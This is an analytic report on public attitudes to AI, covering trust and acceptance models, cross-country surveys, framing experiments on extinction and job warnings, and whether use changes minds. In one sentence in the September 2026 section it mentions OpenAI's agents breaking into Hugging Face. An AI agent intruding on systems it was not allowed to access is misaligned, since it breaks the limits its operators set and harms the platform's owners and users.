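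Each group has one path to acceptance through trust in AI systems and another that goes there directly. The numbers on the paths are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.43 from trust to acceptance means that people who are one standard deviation higher on trust are on average 0.43 standard deviations higher on acceptance, when the other attitudes in the model are the same. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

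If two people have the same knowledge, expected benefits and concern about risks, but one is a standard deviation higher on the institutional attitudes, the model predicts that she is 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust in AI. Each standard deviation of trust is associated with 0.43 standard deviations of acceptance, so the indirect path through trust contributes 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.27. The direct path adds 0.17, for a total of 0.44. About 60% of the link between institutional attitudes and acceptance therefore runs through trust in AI systems.

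The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Attitude | Path to trust in AI | Indirect link to acceptance | Direct link to acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

These results appear to strongly support the trust explanation. Institutional attitudes have the strongest total link with acceptance, more than five times as strong as concern about risks. The model accounts for 72% of the variation in acceptance, and the researchers had obtained similar results from an earlier survey.

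The institutional group, however, combines institutional trust, such as confidence that Google will act in the public interest, with the belief that adequate laws exist. The debate over the backlash needs to keep these apart. The belief about laws is closer to the substance explanation, since it is a judgement about the protections people actually have. We can't tell from the group's single coefficient of 0.62 which of the two matters more. Nor can we separate companies from governments, or either from universities and hospitals, which people trust much more.

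Some of the questions also overlap with acceptance, the outcome the model predicts. One of the four items on safeguards was whether there were "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and anyone who says yes has nearly said that they accept AI. This overlap probably inflates the institutional coefficients.

People do care about harm, since 79% were at least moderately concerned about the risks. The coefficient for risk can still be small, because concern that nearly everyone shares can't do much to explain why some people accept AI and others don't. Expected benefits have a total of 0.32, and they are as much a part of the substance explanation as expected harms.

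Accepting the use of AI in healthcare or hiring differs from letting companies go ahead with more powerful models and more data centres. The survey did not ask about more powerful models or data centres, and it ended more than a year before American opposition to data centres surged. The model is good evidence that attitudes towards institutions and acceptance of AI go together, but we can only guess how strongly they do so for frontier AI in the United States in 2026.

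### Does trust come first?

The University of Melbourne and KPMG report calls trust a "key driver" of acceptance, but its appendix warns that causality between the concepts "cannot and should not be inferred". This warning is correct, because respondents answered all the questions in one sitting and the researchers chose the direction of each relationship in the model.

Michael Siegrist, a risk psychologist who studied attitudes to gene technology around 2000, made the classic argument that acceptance starts with trust. Most people can't assess a complicated technology themselves, so they rely on the institutions that use and regulate it. If they trust those institutions, they see larger benefits and smaller risks, and these perceptions determine whether they accept the technology. For example, a woman who trusts her electricity regulator will believe its assurance about her bills, and so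 see less reason to oppose an AI data centre.

In a 2005 study of British attitudes to genetically modified food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon concluded that people's trust in regulators expressed how acceptable they found the food, and did not cause it. On their account, people start with a general feeling that the technology is good or bad, then answer questions about its risks, benefits and regulators to match. By the same reasoning, someone who already dislikes AI will say they distrust OpenAI, and would probably say the same of whichever company had built ChatGPT.

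People's general feeling about AI could produce a strong correlation between trust and acceptance even if trust had no influence on acceptance. If that feeling had a correlation of 0.84 with each, the correlation between trust and acceptance would be 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70, which is what the survey found. Correlations of 0.84 would be high for noisy survey answers, so a general feeling probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could easily explain a large part of it.

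The two accounts predict different patterns within a single survey. If trust works only by changing perceived risks and benefits, then people who see the same risks and benefits should be about equally accepting, however much they trust the institutions. The model's results go against this strict version of Siegrist's account, because the total institutional link is 0.44 with benefits and risks held constant. But the results don't confirm Poortinga and Pidgeon's account, because trust may affect acceptance in other ways, such as by reassuring people that someone will fix whatever goes wrong.

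If Siegrist is right that institutional trust raises expected benefits, then the 0.44 for institutional trust in the table above is too low, because some of the 0.32 for benefits is an effect of that trust. But the figure is too high if a general liking for AI makes people think well of its institutions.

Changes over time cast doubt on the idea that views of regulation drive trust in AI. University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. Between the two surveys, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, but the average rating of existing safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, while the rating of safeguards rose slightly. Something else must have reduced trust in AI over those two years. It might have been falling confidence in companies, but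 it might equally have been people's own experience with chatbots that make things up.

Gallup's figures for young Americans don't show whether their trust in businesses fell before their views of AI worsened, because both changes happened in the same year. Krugman's point that Americans soured on technology companies before most of them had a view of chatbots is better evidence that the loss of trust came first. But it concerns the country as a whole, and doesn't show that the people who lost faith in Facebook are the ones who now oppose AI.

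A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could do better. With a spring and an autumn interview, researchers could estimate two equations:

acceptance in autumn = *a* × acceptance in spring + *b* × trust in spring

trust in autumn = *c* × trust in spring + *d* × acceptance in spring

If Siegrist is right, *b* should be clearly positive, because among people who were equally accepting in spring, those with more trust should be more accepting by autumn. If Poortinga and Pidgeon are right, *d* should be positive and *b* close to zero. If both are positive, trust and acceptance reinforce each other. The Annenberg surveys of spring and summer 2026 could have tested this if both rounds had included a question about trust in AI companies.

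Even a panel can mislead if some people are more positive than others about everything. If each person is interviewed three or more times, researchers can compare her answers with her own average, which removes those differences. They could also look for events that damage trust in one company without changing what its AI can do, such as a broken promise to a town. If trust is a cause, acceptance of that company's projects should then fall more than acceptance of its competitors' projects. A survey experiment that varies who makes an offer would test more directly whether trust affects acceptance.

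What companies should do depends partly on whether trust causes acceptance. If it does, outside audits and enforceable promises could increase acceptance even among people who don't much like AI. If distrust is mostly an expression of dislike for AI, people who disbelieve developers' promises about data centres could go on disbelieving them even after a company becomes more trustworthy. Amodei's remedy, curing cancer, would work in either case, because a cure could change people's feelings about AI first and their trust afterwards.

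### Judgements of existing rules

A German study approached the problem with a method that doesn't require researchers to draw all the arrows themselves. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling company Forsa had carried out for the German government in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, its "parents". The probability of any complete set of answers is the product of one term for each variable:

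P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

For example, suppose views of the EU's AI Act depended only on politics, and support for legal requirements depended on both politics and views of the Act. The network would then multiply three probabilities: that a person has certain politics, that she holds a certain view of the Act given her politics, and that she supports legal requirements given both. A computer searches for the set of arrows that best fits the data without making the network too complex. Cremaschi and colleagues repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data and kept the arrows that appeared consistently.

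Researchers found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate, and also on their political leanings. Whether people had heard of the rules depended mostly on how interested they were in AI and whether they had looked for information about it.

Together with the Melbourne model, this suggests that people's opinion of existing rules is central to how they think about AI. But the two studies measured different things. The Melbourne survey asked whether current laws were enough to make AI safe, and related the answer to trust in AI and acceptance of it. The German interviewers asked whether the AI Act, then still a proposal, was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, and the network related the answer to support for having legal requirements at all. Someone who calls the Act too strict has partly answered the second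 question already, so a strong link between the two is not very surprising. Wanting AI regulated is also different from accepting it, because many people want rules so that AI can go ahead under them, while others hope the rules will stop it.

The method doesn't settle the direction of influence either. For two linked variables A and B, P(A) × P(B | A) always equals P(B) × P(A | B), so an arrow from A to B fits the data exactly as well as an arrow from B to A. Additional variables can sometimes distinguish the two, but Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some arrows in advance. For instance, they allowed age and politics to influence opinions about AI, but not the other way round. That is sensible for age but less obvious for politics, since a voter might choose a party partly for its position on technology. Their survey variables did not include trust in companies or governments, so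 the network can't show whether such trust influences people's view of the Act.

### Differences between countries

Countries differ far more in their acceptance of AI than Democrats and Republicans do. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the Melbourne survey, reports that people in emerging economies are more trusting than people in advanced ones (57% to 39%). Enthusiasm is particularly high in Asia. Stanford HAI reports that excitement about AI products is highest in China and Indonesia, while North American and European countries mostly combine low excitement with a lot of nervousness.

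Trust in government follows a similar pattern. In the Stanford HAI figures, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States. Average scores from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey give mixed support to the idea that Americans would welcome AI if they had a government they could trust.

| Country | Acceptance of AI (1–5) | Adequacy of safeguards (1–7) | Expected benefits (1–5) | Concern about risks (1–5) |
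|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Norway | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Colombia | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Singapore | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Japan | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| United States | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Acceptance of AI is generally highest in the countries with the best opinion of their safeguards, whereas concern about risks barely predicts it. China and Japan have the same average concern, 3.1, but differ by a full point on acceptance. Colombia is an exception on trust in government, because it accepts AI about as much as Norway and Singapore do. At least half of Colombians had low confidence in their government to use AI in the public interest, whereas most Norwegians and Singaporeans had at least moderate confidence in theirs. Colombians do, however, expect more benefits from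 AI than people in either country. High trust in government may make acceptance easier, but it evidently isn't necessary when people expect enough benefit from AI.

Expected economic growth, rather than trust, may explain why people in emerging economies accept AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers greater relative benefits in these economies, where people may see it as a faster route to prosperity. Consistent with this, 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits in their survey, compared with 79% in advanced ones, while concern about risks was practically the same. People in emerging economies were also more likely to say they had seen or experienced job losses from AI (46% versus 34%). If they accept AI anyway, they presumably expect the gains to make up for those losses. But the survey measured expected benefits from AI, not expectations of national growth, so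 this explanation remains a plausible guess.

Income alone explains less. Singapore and Norway are among the world's richest countries, but both are clearly more accepting than the United States. In the path model, which accounts for people's attitudes, living in an emerging economy had a direct coefficient of at most 0.03. Poorer countries seem to be more accepting because their residents have different expectations and opinions of institutions, so the underlying explanation is whatever produces those differences.

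Some of the gap may not be real, because people in China or Saudi Arabia may hesitate to tell a survey company that their government can't regulate AI. This would inflate the figures for trust in government more than those for whether AI saves time, although respondents who are careful about one answer may be careful about all of them. Fear of criticising the government can't easily explain Norway's figures, since doing so carries no risk there.

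Sampling is probably a bigger problem than candour. The Melbourne survey recruited people online, and 87% of respondents in India and 76% in China had a university degree. The differences between countries persisted after the researchers controlled for age and education, but Indian graduates who take online surveys may still differ from other Indian graduates in ways that matter here. Stanford HAI gives a reason for caution, which is that the survey found more use of AI at work in emerging economies than in rich countries, while data on whole populations show AI adoption rising strongly with national income.

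Even with perfect samples, country averages would not show what influences individuals' trust in AI. People in richer countries tend to trust AI less, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found that high earners were about twice as likely to trust AI as people on lower incomes. Someone relying on the country averages would wrongly expect a pay rise to lower an American's trust in AI.

Trust in government could be a misleading predictor in the same way. Singapore differs from the United States in its schools, media, recent economic growth and experience with technology companies, and any of these might affect both trust and acceptance. With only a few dozen countries, researchers can't control for all of these differences. They would learn more by checking whether, within each country, people who trust their government more are also more accepting of AI. Even then, they would still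 have to work out whether trust or acceptance came first, a question on which Siegrist disagrees with Poortinga and Pidgeon.

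## Experiments on how AI is described

Surveys can't easily show whether trust in institutions comes before acceptance of AI. The effect of a message's wording is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign people to read different versions. Survey experiments can therefore test Baker's claim that gloomy talk turned people against AI.

### Two kinds of framing

Equivalency framing presents the same facts in different words. "AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe" and "AI has a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe" mean the same thing, so anyone who reacts differently to them is reacting to the wording. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of a subject, such as cures or layoffs, so readers get different information and may have good reason to change their minds.

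Polls about a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development come close to equivalency framing. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, the polling company YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support when its question said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter. But the two organisations polled different people, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

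The argument between Baker and Amodei is about emphasis. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman treat an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad a person thinks one aspect of AI is, and each *w* is how much that aspect counts in her overall attitude. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman rates medical progress at +2 and job losses at −3, and weights them equally. Her attitude is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. An article about cures might raise the weight on medicine to 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. She moves from slightly negative to neutral without changing her mind about medicine or jobs, and an article about layoffs the next day could easily reverse the change. A credible plan for displaced workers would instead change her −3 rating of job losses.

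### The size of a typical effect

A treatment effect is the average answer of people who read a text minus the average answer of people who didn't. In an American experiment from 2021, 58% of people who read no message supported further development of AI. Support was 59% among those who read one sentence about AI improving lives, and 55% among those who read one sentence about dangers that "could spell the end of humanity". The effects were +1 point for the hopeful sentence and −3 points for the frightening one, a difference of 4 points.

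In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a local AI data centre and 24% supported one. If better messages moved 4% of all adults from opposing to supporting, opposition would still lead by 61% to 28%. A tie would require moving 20.5%, about five times as many. This calculation favours a larger effect by assuming that everyone reads the messages, but one sentence is a weak treatment, and stronger messaging could move more people.

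Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024 researchers split about 3,000 Americans into three groups. One read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on AI's risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The table shows each article's effect on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

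| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to improve jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No significant effect | −0.22 |
| Wanting scientists to understand all problems before release | No significant effect | +0.31 |

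An effect of +0.24 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on the scale. The −0.67 is equivalent to two readers in three moving down one step, which is a large effect for one article. This is the best experimental evidence for Baker because it concerns support for development itself, not just worry.

The published results give the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply that test to the control group, so the article readers may have been slightly more patient to begin with.

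In both experiments bad news had about three times the effect of good news. That supports Baker's complaint that warnings do damage, but it is discouraging for his remedy, since a cheerful article would make up for only about a third of the harm done by a gloomy one. (This assumes the two effects simply add up, which the 2024 experiment did not test.)

Framing can also affect trust. In a 2026 German experiment with 862 people, those who read an article presenting AI as progress trusted AI more than those who read one presenting it as a risk. Better descriptions might therefore work partly by raising trust, although the experiment measured trust in the technology, not in the companies that make it.

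### Warnings of extinction

Amodei's critics object most to his talk of catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this kind of message. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as many critics of the AI industry claim.

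Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, with samples balanced for sex and political ideology. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

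Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact, and in Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the answers.

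| Belief | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
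| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

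The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42 in Study 2, disappeared in the larger Study 3. People in Study 3 also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

The results are awkward for both Baker and the industry's critics. If talk of extinction made people dislike AI in general, it should also have raised concern about immediate harms, which included job loss, the objection to AI that people give most consistently in polls. That concern did rise in Study 1, but by less than concern about catastrophe, and the effect was weaker and statistically unconvincing in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi's article does not report effects on support for regulation or for AI development, so the headlines might have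 changed those views in some other way.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the finding as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals. It points out that such talk could still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate, and that surveys of individuals would not detect this effect.

### Warnings about jobs

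Amodei's best-known warning was about entry-level jobs disappearing within one to five years. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar warning in March 2024, a year before he made his. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast.

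Together, the forecasts raised worry about unemployment only modestly and did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses. Oddly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. This may mean little, since an effect that passes the significance threshold may not differ reliably from one that narrowly misses it. UC Merced also reports that closer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, as Baker's argument would suggest, but people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date.

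Other researchers told workers how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs and asked them about regulating it. They also found only modest responses. One reason may be that most people already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so another warning added little.

Campaigners have nevertheless concluded that jobs are the best subject to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group that wants the public to demand AI regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

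Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. This ranking is useful to a campaigner, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because the test had no control group and did not ask people what they thought of AI before and after the messages. The jobs message may have ranked first because it repeats what people already believe, in which case it would change few minds.

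### The same message from different speakers

Researchers have to vary the speaker as well as the message to separate the effects of framing from those of trust. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, others read that its electricity use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Each message came from a scientist for some readers and from a news outlet for others.

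Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The message therefore mattered far more than its source, which made little difference. Across all the outcomes, the source significantly affected only whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge.

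The evidence here that framing matters more than trust is weaker than it first appears. The news version reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the authority of science, and neither speaker had a commercial interest. Amodei's claim is about people who suspect that AI companies want to exploit them. To test it, researchers would have to attribute the same paragraph to Anthropic, a hospital, a trade union and a regulator.

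Views on policy moved far less than beliefs. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points overall but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5, on an equally wide scale. The positive text reduced support for regulation by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less inclined to use it, whereas the positive text did neither. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference arose partly because their positive text dealt mainly with energy-saving buildings and the negative one with AI in general.

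### China and corporate power

AI companies and their allies also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. This message has worked well on politicians. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The public is less persuaded by talk of an AI race. In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that when voters were made to choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular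 than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with an interest in restricting AI. By contrast, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race.

Someone may want America to lead and still put safety first. More importantly, these polls asked everyone about China, so they can't show how hearing about China affects opinion. To measure that, researchers would need to mention the race with China to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone whether AI development should go ahead.

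Messages about corporate power have the same problem. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion based on a survey of 2,774 British adults in December 2025, found that describing regulation as "reining in billionaire tech power" appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This popularity doesn't show that the message changes anyone's view.

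The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that researches communication, gives nearly opposite advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. The advice may differ because Diffusion was looking for a message that unites voters, while FrameWorks wanted people to understand how AI could serve the public. FrameWorks' experiments, on 7,867 American adults, also concerned bias in AI. They ran between July 2022 and March 2023, and much has happened since then.

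### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinion immediately after people read something, and none of the 2025 and 2026 publications reports what happened when the same people also read an opposing message. The measured effects are therefore probably upper limits for real life, where Zuckerberg's essay and a story about layoffs can appear on the same screen. But repetition could make the real effects larger, since people may see hundreds of similar headlines in a year.

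Two studies give hints about how long the effects last. In one, researchers informed workers about AI and its consequences for society, and the effect on the workers' attitudes lasted for days, but the study provided information rather than merely changing the emphasis. In the other, Diffusion had people rate five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale of 0 to 100. Messages did best when they identified who was responsible, what was at stake and what should happen. Hopeful messages without a responsible person or a plan scored well while people were listening but, according to *What the UK public thinks about AI*, "collapsed on reflection". If an independent experiment finds the same, that would count against Baker's request to Amodei, which was more or less for optimism without a plan.

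### The September 2026 warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came closest to a real-world test of an extinction warning. On 8 September he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew 142 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

News coverage over the next ten days suggested that the public had become frightened of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cited a poll by the news site Politico as evidence that most Americans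 believed the industry's warnings.

But most Americans had already believed the warnings. In October 2025 a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The difference between 53% and 63% doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because the questions were different. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's 10% might well call that a moderate risk but would hardly call extinction likely.

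Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life with the same wording before and after the warnings. The share expecting more harm than good was two points lower in late September than in March. Two polls of about 1,400 people, the size of the March sample, can differ by nearly 4 points by chance, so a small rise in the share expecting harm is possible but a large one is very unlikely. The share who thought AI was moving too fast in September was also within the range of polls from earlier in the year.

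A warning about extinction could still raise fear of extinction without affecting what people expect in daily life, which is roughly what one would predict from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The best available comparison on extinction covers three years instead of a few weeks. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Warnings alone don't explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have heard more of them or grown more suspicious of an industry close to the Trump administration. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in the week of the warnings.

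Even a clear jump in September could have had several causes. Americans had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Data centres were an issue in the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was organising a briefing on AI's dangers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

The warning had a more visible effect on politicians. Axios reported that within two days Democrats in Congress were calling for new rules, and that even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours competing with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that extinction messages don't mobilise the public. That may still be true, but such messages can apparently lead to pressure on an industry through Congress even when public opinion barely changes.

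Other politicians blamed the people giving the warnings. On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei, accusing him of "panic-inducing commentary". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that might kill them (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). That is a fair question about Anthropic, but the polls provide little evidence that September's warnings caused a general panic.

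### Advertising by AI companies

Companies can also advertise to change how people see AI. Anthropic ran a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping in the street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought the advertisement was satire.

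Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that advertising safety backfires because it makes people think of danger. By the 1930s, airlines had learned to avoid showing mountains, night flights or even maintenance work in their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie.

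The airline comparison doesn't show that avoiding mention of danger makes people more confident. Pan Am's campaign failed because of a bomb, not because the word "safe" had frightened passengers. Airlines could also leave safety out of their advertisements because regulators inspected their aircraft and investigators published the causes of crashes. AI companies are subject to much less outside scrutiny of this kind.

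Gioino does not report how viewers responded to Anthropic's advertisement. Polls had already worsened before September, but the advertisement was one of many things Americans saw in those months. A company could measure its advertisement's effect by showing it in randomly chosen cities and comparing opinion there with opinion elsewhere, both immediately and a few months later. It should ask people whether they would accept a data centre nearby as well as whether they liked the advertisement.

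## Whether use, information and discussion change minds

People can learn much more about AI from months of using it, or a weekend spent discussing it, than from a one-minute advertisement. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), a summary of a public forum on AI systems that act for their users, stresses education as a way to build trust. That advice fits the knowledge-deficit explanation, the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. If this explanation is right, people should warm to AI after they try it, those who know more should be more favourable, and opposition should fall as chatbots spread.

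### Rising use and worsening views

The last prediction has so far failed for the United States as a whole. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Quinnipiac University found a smaller fall, from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. Yet over the same eleven months, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. Gallup also found that the share of people calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

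People who use AI a lot are much more optimistic about it than people who don't. NORC asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, Aug 2025 | Share of adults, Nov 2025 | "Worse", Aug | "Worse", Nov | "Better", Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19% | 21% | 34% | 31% | 66% |
| Weekly | 15% | 16% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
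| Occasional | 25% | 26% | 57% | 63% | 30% |
| Never | 42% | 38% | 61% | 65% | 19% |

Users of AI can be more favourable towards it than non-users even while use grows and the population as a whole becomes less favourable. Suppose that 50 people in 100 use AI, and that 20 of the users (40%) and 30 of the non-users (60%) expect it to do harm, which makes 50 pessimists. A year later 60 people use it, and 30 of them (50%) and 26 of the 40 non-users (65%) expect harm. There are now 56 pessimists, because both groups have become more pessimistic. If each group had kept its original rate of pessimism, the ten new users would have reduced the total only from 50 to 48.

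The actual growth in users would have had a similarly small effect. In November, about 48% of users (all three groups combined) thought AI would make society worse, 17 points fewer than among people who never used it. The share of users had grown by 13 points since April. Even if using AI caused the entire gap, that growth would have reduced pessimism by only 0.13 × 17, or about 2 points. In fact, NORC recorded 51% saying "worse" in August and 54% in November, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

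There is also good reason to doubt that use caused the entire gap. Occasional users were almost as pessimistic as people who had never tried AI (63% and 65%), so trying it apparently does little to reduce pessimism. The large differences are between occasional, weekly and daily users, as we would expect if people who like AI choose to use it more. But regular use may also reveal benefits that occasional use doesn't, and we can't separate the two explanations with these surveys.

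Self-selection can even raise the share of pessimists in both groups when nobody has changed their mind. In the example, suppose that ten non-users start using AI because their employer requires it, and five of them are pessimists. Pessimism rises from 40% to 42% among users and from 60% to 62.5% among the remaining non-users, but there are still 50 pessimists in total. Movement between the groups therefore can't explain a rise across the whole population, such as the one in Quinnipiac's poll. To measure the effect of use, researchers could give a random half of non-users a free subscription and some training, then compare the two halves a few months later.

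### What better-informed people think

People who say they know a lot about AI have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were also at least somewhat excited, compared with 12% of the second. The first group was a little more favourable overall, with 54% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 61% of the second.

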